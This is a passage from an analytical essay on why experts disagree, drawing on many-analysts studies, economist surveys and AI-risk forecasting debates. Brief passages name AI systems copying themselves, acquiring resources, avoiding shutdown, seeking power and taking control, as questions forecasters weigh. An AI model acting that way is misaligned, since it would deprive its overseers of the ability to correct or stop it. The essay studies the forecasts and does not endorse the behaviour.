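*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025) had 146 teams answer the same question three times, with less freedom each time, to find out which decisions matter. The teams used a large government survey to estimate how much DACA changed the chance that eligible people worked full-time. DACA is an American programme, begun in 2012, that allows some immigrants who arrived illegally as children to stay and work.

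In the first stage, the teams could design the study as they liked. In the second, the organisers specified which people the programme had affected and whom to compare them with. In the third, the organisers also supplied a cleaned dataset, with the right people selected and the variables ready to use.

| Stage | Median estimate (percentage points) | Middle half of estimates | Width of that range | Middle half of sample sizes |
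|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 3.0 | 1.4 to 5.1 | 3.7 | 61,600 to 356,787 |
| Same research design | 3.2 | 1.5 to 5.8 | 4.3 | 18,981 to 48,125 |
| Same design and cleaned data | 5.0 | 3.1 to 5.8 | 2.7 | 17,379 to 17,382 |

Huntington-Klein and Portner give more weight to more precise estimates in their main results, which makes the widths 3.1, 4.0 and 2.4 points. They consider the drop from 4.0 to 2.4 meaningful, but the overall variance did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Even in the third and final stage, when the teams had identical data, estimates ranged from −81 to +65 points.

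The second stage was meant to produce more agreement than the first but didn't, largely because only 20% to 25% of the teams followed the definition of the affected group exactly. Some deviations were tiny, such as including people who arrived in the country at 16 when the instructions said under 16. A few teams selected non-veterans instead of veterans, probably because they misread the survey's codes. Teams that followed the definition exactly tended to get the higher estimates that became typical in the third stage, while many others stayed close to the first-stage results.

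Much of the disagreement therefore came from data cleaning, which readers of a study rarely see. In the first stage, the teams' samples ranged from 681 observations to more than 29 million. Reviewers usually examine which other characteristics a study adjusts for, but this choice had little effect on the estimates, even though the teams used 333 different sets of characteristics in 435 analyses. How they adjusted for a characteristic seemed to matter more. Analyses that assumed a steady effect for each extra year of age gave an average estimate of 5.8 points, compared with 2.4 for those that estimated the effect of each age separately, though these analyses may also have differed in other ways.

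The median estimate also rose. A government that had taken the first-stage median as the expert consensus would have used a figure 40% lower than the same experts' third-stage median. The third-stage median isn't necessarily closer to the truth, because the organisers' definitions also changed which people the teams were comparing.

The teams did not divide into lasting camps the way political parties do. A team's estimate in the first stage barely predicted its estimate in the third, and researchers' experience and background did not predict their results. This kind of disagreement may be easier to resolve, since nobody has a long-held position to defend. But it also means that a government that wanted to avoid a treaty could probably find a competent analysis to justify doing so. Borjas and Breznau warn that AI may make such searches much easier.

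### How much the disagreement matters

At every stage of the DACA study, at least three quarters of the estimates were positive. Most teams would therefore have given the same answer to an official who only needed to know whether the programme increased full-time work, but not to one who needed to know whether the increase was above 4 points. Similarly, two governments may be able to agree that an AI system failed a safety test before they can agree on how dangerous the failure makes it.

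Published findings may also hold up better than the many-analysts studies suggest. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* re-examined 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share their data and code. When the researchers varied the original analyses, 72% of the statistically significant estimates remained significant and in the same direction. However, varying an existing analysis is a different test from having each team design a study from the beginning.

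AI systems given the same data also reach different conclusions. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave language models a dataset, a hypothesis and a precise statement of what to estimate. Across three datasets, separate runs often disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used AI agents to re-analyse ten published papers and found some much more robust than others. Every alternative analysis that overturned a paper's conclusion had passed an independent validity check.

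A government also can't settle the matter by counting how many teams support each answer. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) points out that estimates from a single dataset are not independent. If 70 teams find the same effect in one survey, they may all be finding the same chance pattern in that survey's data. In the earlier example of the ministers, five results could raise an estimate from 5% to above 95% only because they came from five independent tests.

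### What the teams did not do

The teams in these studies hardly communicated with each other. In the immigration study, they rated descriptions of other teams' models but did not see the results. The economics study came slightly closer to a discussion. After each stage, the organisers paired a random two thirds of the researchers to review each other's work anonymously. The researchers could then revise their analyses, but most didn't, and the reviews did not reduce the spread.

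This is a weak test of the effect of discussion, because each researcher received one written review and was free to ignore it. These studies don't contradict Aumann's theorem and its successors, which concern people who know each other's estimates, often after several rounds of exchange. The studies do show that sharing data is not enough to produce agreement on facts, even among specialists. A conversation might quickly correct a mistake such as selecting non-veterans, but it might be much less help when two experts both understand the data and disagree about which people make a fair comparison.

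## Surveys of economists on facts, values and policy

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that people who disagree about economic policy usually do so because they expect different results from it, such as how many jobs a higher minimum wage would destroy. If Friedman was right, better evidence should bring them together, as ControlAI expects it to do for governments. Economists are a good test case because they share training, journals and data. When they still disagree, it is unlikely that one side hasn't heard the arguments.

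*Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?* (Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba, 1997) surveyed 65 specialists in labour economics and 69 in public economics (the study of taxes and government spending) at 40 leading American universities. The economists said how strongly they favoured or opposed proposals in their own field. They also estimated relevant quantities, such as the effect of job training on earnings, and gave a range they were 95% sure contained the true figure. Finally, they answered four questions about values, such as how much the government should redistribute income and whether efficiency matters more than equity.

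On a typical proposal, the economists' answers were about as widely spread as if they had marked the scale at random. At least three quarters of the economists took the same side on only one of the 13 proposals, a 25-cent rise in the tax on a gallon of petrol.

The economists' policy positions followed their values much more closely than their estimates. The typical correlation between values and policy positions was 0.53 among labour economists and 0.35 among public economists, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The typical correlation between estimates and policy positions was 0.18 among labour economists and 0.13 among public economists.

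Correlations alone can mislead, because economists' values and estimates may themselves be correlated. An economist who wants more redistribution may also think that a higher minimum wage eliminates few jobs. Fuchs and colleagues therefore used regression, which in effect compares economists who have the same values and political party but different estimates, and economists who have the same estimates but different values. Values made a statistically significant difference on 11 of the 13 proposals, and estimates did on three. Party made no significant difference on any of them once the regression included values.

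The table shows how much of the variation in views on five of the proposals each factor explains by itself.

| Proposal | Values alone | Estimates alone |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 53% | 1% |
| Let workers form a union by signing cards | 50% | 7% |
| End a federal affirmative action programme | 32% | 18% |
| Expand tax-favoured retirement accounts | 17% | 13% |
| Fund schools from state instead of local taxes | 6% | 23% |

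Among economists with similar values, those who expected a higher minimum wage to eliminate more teenage jobs were about as likely to support it as those who expected it to eliminate fewer. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that labour economists may care more about who gains from the policy than about the lost jobs.

School funding was the clearest exception. Economists who thought state funding would raise test scores tended to favour it, and their values made little difference. Almost everyone wants higher test scores, which may be why the factual question was decisive. This result is encouraging for MIRI because almost everyone also wants to avoid extinction. But governments that share that goal may still accept different levels of risk.

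The economists were also too sure of their estimates. If their ranges had been as reliable as they thought, only about 5% would have missed the true figure. Nobody knows the true figures, so Fuchs and colleagues checked how many ranges left out the group's median estimate. On a typical question, 29% of labour economists' ranges and 22% of public economists' ranges left out the median. Different readings of the questions could explain some of this, but could explain all of it only if they accounted for about four fifths of the variation in estimates.

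Such overconfidence makes agreement harder, because an expert who has almost ruled out a colleague's figure has little reason to move towards it. Experts can overcome this, as labour economists did on the effect of unions on wages. Most put it at 10% to 15%, and only 8% gave a range that left out the median. Fuchs and colleagues credit this agreement to H. Gregg Lewis, an economist who spent many years working out why studies of the question had reached different answers. No one did similar work in the many-analysts studies, and AI safety institutes might need someone to do it if their tests disagreed.

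### Whether values come first

Robin Hanson writes in *On Policy, Fact Experts Ignore Facts* that he starts each year's health economics course by telling students that the data will not change their opinions on health policy. He relies on these surveys and an earlier one, in which 50 leading health economists mostly agreed about what determines health and health spending but disagreed about policy. He concludes that economists' values almost entirely determine their policy opinions.

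That goes too far, because most of the variation in views remains unexplained. Values, estimates and party together explained about 45% of it on a typical labour proposal and 21% on a typical public economics one. The method also favoured values as an explanation. Supporting redistribution in general is close to supporting higher welfare payments, so one naturally predicts the other. Meanwhile, the estimates covered only some of the relevant facts. For the petrol tax, the regression included how much drivers cut back when prices rise but not the damage from pollution, which an economist might care about more.

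Values may depend on beliefs about facts. For example, someone may favour redistribution because they think it reduces crime, and would change their mind if they learned it didn't. Fuchs and colleagues raise this possibility, and the economist Bryan Caplan similarly replied to Hanson that learning facts may change people's values. Hanson thought this unlikely but wanted to see data on how opinions change over time.

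Economists' values and estimates were correlated more often than chance would produce, though weakly, at about 0.15 to 0.18. A survey taken once can't show whether economists choose estimates that suit their values, as Borjas and Breznau suspect immigration researchers did, or form their values partly from what they believe about the economy.

Fuchs and colleagues ran one small experiment. Half of the labour economists gave their estimates before their policy views, and the other half gave them after. The order made no significant difference, except that economists who gave their estimates first were less likely to support higher welfare payments. One such result among six proposals could be chance, and the economists were thinking about what they already believed, not learning something new. Fuchs and colleagues didn't ask the economists what evidence would change their minds, and recommended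 that later surveys do so.

### Consensus and ideology in an elite panel

The best evidence that economists converge comes from a panel of professors at seven top American departments. The University of Chicago's business school set up the panel and regularly asks its members whether they agree with a statement about economic policy. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) analysed the first 80 questions. Only 6% of answers opposed the majority's side, and on 32 questions nobody did.

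Agreement was strongest where economists had done the most research. Gordon and Dahl estimate that economists were about 25 percentage points less likely to be uncertain, and 8 points less likely to oppose the consensus, on subjects with a large research literature than on subjects with none. Economists disagreed most about whether fracking for natural gas would significantly increase American exports, a subject they had barely studied. Gordon and Dahl conclude that prior beliefs matter mainly where evidence is scarce. They also looked for liberal and conservative camps and found none.

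Their definition of consensus was generous, however. They treated "uncertain" as compatible with either side, so a question on which 41% were uncertain and 54% disagreed counted as full agreement. By a stricter standard, 30% of answers differed from the most common one. They also judged the size of each literature themselves. And research may not have produced the agreement, since some questions may be easier both to study and to agree on.

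Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, add that many of the questions were too easy to be a good test of consensus. Few mainstream economists would defend the gold standard, for example, or deny that people who refuse vaccines put others at risk. They re-examined the panel using 47 economists' answers to nearly 200 questions, and looked for a pattern in the disagreements that remained.

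Researchers found that economists' survey answers varied along a dimension that ran from support for government intervention to support for free markets. Economists who approved of the Obama administration's 2009 stimulus, for instance, were also more likely to favour a higher minimum wage and to think that Amazon was using its market power to restrict the supply of books. This dimension explained 10% to 12% of the variation in answers. When the researchers shuffled the answers at random 1,000 times, they never got a pattern that strong. Economists also kept similar positions over time, with a correlation of 0.85 between their scores on earlier and later questions.

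An economist's position on this scale correlated with their political ties and workplace. Those who had served in Republican administrations or belonged to conservative think tanks leaned towards free markets, though there were only five of them. Professors at Chicago, Stanford and Yale also leaned that way more than those at Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley. Where economists had trained made no clear difference, so departments may be hiring like-minded colleagues more than changing students' views. Economists who shared co-authors also tended to have similar views.

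Gordon and Dahl probably missed this pattern because they searched for separate groups. Van Gunten and colleagues found that economists are spread along a line, with many in the middle and no gap between two camps. Gordon and Dahl also ran a test that could in principle have detected such a line, but they applied it to only some of the first 80 questions.

Elite economists agree on a great deal, but when they disagree on politically contested questions, their disagreements partly follow ideology. The panel overwhelmingly agreed that the 2009 stimulus had lowered unemployment, but was more divided about whether its benefits would exceed its costs. To answer the second question, economists have to forecast the costs and judge how much a job is worth.

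Nobody has built a superintelligence, so researchers have no direct evidence of how one would behave. In this respect, superintelligence is more like fracking in 2012 than the gold standard. Gordon and Dahl's results give some reason to expect agreement on narrower questions that researchers can study repeatedly, such as how often current AI systems resist being shut down.

### What economists expect from AI

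*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separates two disagreements that people often confuse, one about how fast AI will advance and one about what advanced AI would do to the economy. For the study, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public.

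Participants considered three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks. They estimated how likely each scenario was and forecast economic growth and other outcomes in each. They also gave low and high figures for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast, to show how unsure they were.

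On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Their median forecast for annual growth up to 2030 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario.

To find out where the differences came from, Karger and colleagues combined all the forecasts. In effect, they picked a scenario at random according to its probability, then a forecaster, and then an outcome from that forecaster's range. The outcomes vary for four reasons. The researchers calculated how much of the variance each contributes, and the table gives their results for economists. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

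| Source of the variation | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

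Most of the variation in forecasts reflects individual economists' own uncertainty rather than disagreement between them. They disagreed far more about the effects of AI than about its progress. By contrast, Tom Cunningham had argued in a 2025 review of AI growth forecasts that forecasters disagree mainly about the technology, not the economics.

The method can detect disagreement about AI progress when it matters. In an example from Karger and colleagues, one imaginary forecaster gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% otherwise. Another gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. Their disagreement about AI progress contributes 11% of the variance, while their disagreement about its effects contributes only 3%.

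The surveyed economists also disagreed about AI progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario less than a 7% chance, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. But they expected growth to be only about one percentage point higher in that scenario than in the others, so raising that probability from 7% to 20% would raise an economist's overall growth forecast by about 0.13 points. Their growth forecasts within the rapid scenario differed much more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9% to 4.5%. The speed of progress would matter far more to people who expect advanced AI to multiply growth tenfold. The survey probably included few of them, which may partly explain why Cunningham reached a different conclusion.

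Some of the disagreement about effects may also be disagreement about AI itself, since two economists could imagine quite different machines when they read the "rapid" description. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it made little difference, judging by participants' written explanations. The calculation also combined the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counted some disagreement about which of those two was more likely as disagreement about effects. Even so, disagreement within the rapid scenario alone accounts for 5.6% of the variance in 2030 growth, far more than the 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario will happen.

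The median economist in a separate panel, surveyed in February 2026, gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in this survey, but made the same overall growth forecast of 2.5% for 2030. Both surveys came before most of 2026's advances in AI, so economists may well think rapid progress is more likely now. These results suggest that this would not make them agree about its effects.

None of these questions was about extinction, but two governments could similarly agree that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 and disagree completely about whether it would kill everyone. Evidence of faster progress would not settle that disagreement.

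### Similar forecasts, different policies

Economists and the public made similar forecasts but wanted different policies. For 2030, their median growth forecasts were 2.5% and 2.4% respectively, and they expected labour force participation of 61% and 62%. The table shows each group's support for four of the survey's six proposals.

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
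|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for workers displaced by automation | 72% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| More generous unemployment insurance for them | 62% | 56% | 63% | 64% |
| $1,000 a month for every adult | 37% | 35% | 39% | 48% |
| A government job for anyone who wants one | 14% | 35% | 29% | 57% |

The groups broadly agreed on retraining and unemployment insurance, but the public was four times as likely as economists to support a job guarantee. Economists' forecasts don't explain their opposition to the guarantee, since they expected it to raise labour force participation more than any other proposal. Most economists also supported better unemployment insurance, though they expected it to have no effect on growth or participation. Karger and colleagues infer that broader economic and social considerations mattered more to economists than their forecasts of growth and participation.

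Some of those considerations may be factual. Economists may expect a job guarantee to be wasteful or hard to run, and members of the public might agree if they heard the reasons. Economists, in turn, might give more weight to the security of a guaranteed job if they talked to people who had been out of work. The participants reported their views without debating them, so the survey can't show who would have changed their mind. Far fewer Democrats supported a $15 minimum wage after the weekend of discussion in America in One Room, which suggests that discussion could close at least some of the gap over a job guarantee.

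## Long debates between experts on AI risk

The economists in those surveys did not debate each other, and the teams in the many-analysts studies hardly talked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has twice organized debates on AI risk. People who disagreed about the chance of extinction argued for weeks or months, and the institute compared their estimates. If understanding the arguments produces agreement about the danger, those estimates should have converged.

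The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats made forecasts together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

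Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the near future.

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of the tournament's participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may not have been typical.

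### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI alone, with 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and people in the effective altruism movement had recommended them.

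For eight weeks the participants read background material, heard from AI experts, and argued on an online platform and in moderated video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

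| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The groups' estimates still did not overlap. The medians ended at about 0.1% and 20%, where Ana and Ben began in the earlier example.

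The debate may not have caused even this small movement. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three gave the policy response as the reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now looked more likely. Only one cited a better understanding of evidence about the risk itself, namely how often other species had died out after humans arose. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. There was no comparison group that followed the news without debating, so we can't separate the effect of the debate from that of the news.

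The reasons about policy also make the estimates awkward to use. A government could treat the lower estimate as a reason to do less, even though it fell because people expected governments to do more.

Small shifts may be normal for adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when researchers asked scholars whether their own collaborations had changed either side's beliefs, about 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

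### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement. The first, which matters most to MIRI and ControlAI, was that participants had not engaged enough or had not understood each other. The report found moderate evidence against this. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. Testing MIRI's claim requires a separate check on understanding like this one. The sceptics could state the case for extinction after hearing it at length, and their median estimate of the risk was about one in 800.

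The concerned group began its own summary with the point that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The sceptics left that point out when they summarised the concerned position, as a reader noted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results. A person who has missed it may hear only a long chain of events that must all happen before AI kills everyone, which sounds improbable. So the sceptics understood most of the argument, but possibly not the point that the concerned group put first.

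### Why the best questions would close so little of the gap

The two groups might instead have agreed about how AI works but expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they could settle the dispute by waiting to see who was right. To test this, the participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view on the main dispute. Most of their questions would have an answer by 2030.

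Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how much its answer would change one person's estimate on average, and by how much it would change the gap between two people's estimates. The average weights each answer by how likely people think it is, so a question about a dramatic event scores low if nobody thinks the event will happen.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how the gap score works. A sceptic and a concerned participant consider whether safety evaluators will find a certain dangerous ability in an AI system by 2030.

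| | Sceptic | Concerned | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 30% | 50% | |
| Chance of catastrophe, today | 1% | 20% | 19 |
| Chance of catastrophe, if they find it | 3% | 24% | 21 |
| Chance of catastrophe, if they don't | 0.14% | 16% | 15.9 |

If an observer gives the finding a 40% chance, midway between the two people's estimates, the average future gap is 0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 15.9, or 17.9 points. Resolving the question would therefore narrow the current 19-point gap by about 1.1 points on average, or 6%. The finding would widen the gap to 21 points, because it would alarm the already more worried person more than the other. The gap would narrow, to 15.9 points, only if the evaluators found nothing.

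The question can be expected to narrow the gap only because the two people disagree about what the evaluators will find. Each person's current estimate is already the average of the estimates they might end up with, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. If both gave the finding the same probability, the average future gap would equal the present one, unless the lower estimate might end up above the higher one. The institute similarly notes about its own search that if a single question could be expected to settle a large disagreement, the disagreement would probably be smaller already.

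The real participants' best question for bringing the groups together was much like the invented one. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

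Some questions were more informative for individual participants. At least half of each group had a question that was at least 5% to 10% as informative as knowing whether AI would cause a catastrophe. For example, a concerned participant who put the risk of catastrophe at 25% might give some event a 20% chance of happening, and expect to lower their estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. The drop would be substantial, but the participant thinks the event is unlikely.

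The groups also had different cruxes. The concerned group mostly wanted to know how research on controlling AI would go. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and about AI systems seeking power in harmful ways in the real world. Research that answered one group's questions would often not change the other group's views. Topics that dominate public discussion, such as AI's effect on the economy over the next few years and progress in many AI abilities, were weak cruxes for both groups.

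One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people would take a shift among those they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence, though conformity could also explain it.

### The same danger on different timetables

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (median probabilities of 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned). They also gave similar chances that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years (medians of 30% for sceptics and 40% for the concerned). Severe harm meant extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

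The two groups expected these things at very different times. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group put most of its probability of disaster before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole period. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

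The disagreement about timing probably matters more for a treaty. A government that expects AI to take over in about 2450 has centuries to learn more and little reason to give anything up now. People who give similar totals may also fear different outcomes, since one person's 35% could be mostly the chance of extinction and another's mostly the chance of misery.

Some of the sceptics wanted action anyway. One wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity warranted the same policy response as a 25% chance, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being ‘too damn high’." Another called 1% a high risk. These participants apparently agreed with the concerned group about policy, even though their estimates of the risk were lower by a factor of a hundred or more.

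### Different starting points about the world

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics' starting point was that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought a sudden end to humanity was unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans spread. This group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a way of predicting the future.

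These are differences in priors and in how people read evidence, and both can survive any amount of honest discussion, as the mathematics showed. But readers of the institute's announcement questioned whether these differences amount to a worldview. One objected that the concerned group might trust long arguments only when they are about AI, which could be special pleading. Another thought the difference came from the subject. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a sceptic can point to history, while anyone who expects a break with history has to explain why.

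Another reader sided with the sceptics, writing that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument is probably bad if it fails to move skilled forecasters anywhere near its conclusion. The reader added that the superforecasters would have lost little by going up to 2% or 3%, whereas people who work on AI safety have a stake in believing that their work may save the world. This is a reasonable argument about whom to trust, but it depends on the forecasters being good at predicting AI.

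### What 22 people can show

The organisers chose participants for the strength of their disagreement. The median superforecaster in the tournament had given extinction from AI a 0.38% chance, almost four times the sceptics' starting median for a slightly broader disaster. People with firm and well-rehearsed views are unlikely to change them in eight weeks, and most ministers have no such views. The project therefore provides little evidence about ControlAI's claim that a first serious conversation changes minds. It is more relevant to later meetings between two governments' specialists, after each government has had its own specialists on the subject for years.

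Another difficulty is that the definition of existential catastrophe leaves out a future in which AI takes control, the economy booms and some people stay alive, which some critics consider more likely than extinction. One concerned participant who lowered an estimate had moved probability from catastrophe to such a takeover, and so may not have become any more hopeful. But the definition does not explain most of the disagreement. On whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were 32% and 1%.

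*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects to asking for a single probability. Two people can know the same things about a die and still give different chances of rolling a star. If one side has a star and three others might, someone who counts only the known star will say 1/6, and someone who counts every possible star will say 4/6. Uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, so some of the gap between 0.12% and 20% could arise this way. But people had eight weeks of discussion in which to notice this confusion, and a gap of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain by wording.

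### Where the arguments part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) reached a similar diagnosis from very different evidence. In *Why They Disagree*, they analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, many of them AI researchers and executives, had said about the dangers of AI. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into its premises and sort these by type. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper lists the types as definitions, facts, causes and morals. A revision in September 2026, which covers episodes up to March of that year, separates forecasts from facts about the present.

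On existential risk, the researchers compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones and found that 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. They then looked for the root of each contradiction, a disagreement that would remain even if the two sides settled all their others. Disagreements about definitions make up the small remainder in both columns.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
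|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who appeared in separate episodes, are a typical pair. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and expects good AI systems to contain bad ones, as spam filters contain spam. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to rewrite themselves, and argues that a mistake that causes extinction can't be fixed afterwards. More generally, the optimists tended to see AI as something engineers design and can therefore control, while the pessimists tended to think its behaviour emerges without anyone planning it.

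Forecasts and causal claims are both claims about the world, so on this evidence the guests disagreed mainly about facts. In the survey by Fuchs and colleagues, values explained economists' positions better than their estimates did, but those economists were choosing policies, while the podcast guests were mostly saying how dangerous AI is. LeCun and Yampolskiy can both want to avoid extinction and still differ about how much progress they would give up to reduce a small chance of it, a question that a debate about a ban would raise immediately.

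The method may also miss values that guests took for granted. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the guest never stated and the models had to infer, and value premises were the most likely to be unstated. Two people checked the extracted arguments for a sample of 30 speakers. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models did detect disagreements over values when guests discussed AI companions, and that the 2023 collaboration, which gave participants months to reveal hidden values, pointed to the same conclusion. The debate about companions was too small to establish that values mattered more there than elsewhere.

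Koçak and colleagues are fairly hopeful about this kind of disagreement, because evidence can correct forecasts and tests can check causal claims. But the 2023 participants spent eight weeks looking for such evidence and found little that would arrive by 2030. Yampolskiy's point about second chances also poses a problem for any decisive test.

### Whether events persuade people when arguments don't

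The sceptics said demonstrations would change their minds more than theory would, and AI has since advanced faster than either side of the 2022 tournament expected. The median superforecaster expected an AI to first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Forecasters have continued to make errors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, by a little. This weakens the argument that a case for AI risk must be poor if it can't persuade superforecasters. It does not show that the concerned group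 is right about extinction, since someone can predict AI's abilities well and still be wrong about what it will do with them.

The best record of how views have changed is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 and spring 2026 to a question about AI's impact on society by 2040. The question uses a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

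| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. Both groups moved in the same direction, but the superforecasters moved almost twice as far. We would expect this pattern if the groups were converging on the evidence, and it apparently resulted from nine months of news, without any organised debate. However, the changes were small, and about three quarters of the panellists who answered both times stayed within one level of their earlier answer. The public hardly moved, so the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64. This could make it harder for governments that accept the superforecasters' view to win voters' support for a treaty.

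On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress from AI, or think serious harm more likely, than the experts do. The median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected this by 2030. In the panel's next wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%.

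A disaster that kills 50 people is very far from extinction, and the experts consider a much larger one unlikely. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Their explanations for their disagreements sounded much like those from 2023. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before a larger one.

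AI models' forecasts of this risk also differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard of forecasts from four leading AI models, launched after one model had matched superforecasters on the institute's accuracy test. The models' median forecast for the chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale by 2050 was 6%, compared with the human experts' 2%, and the individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

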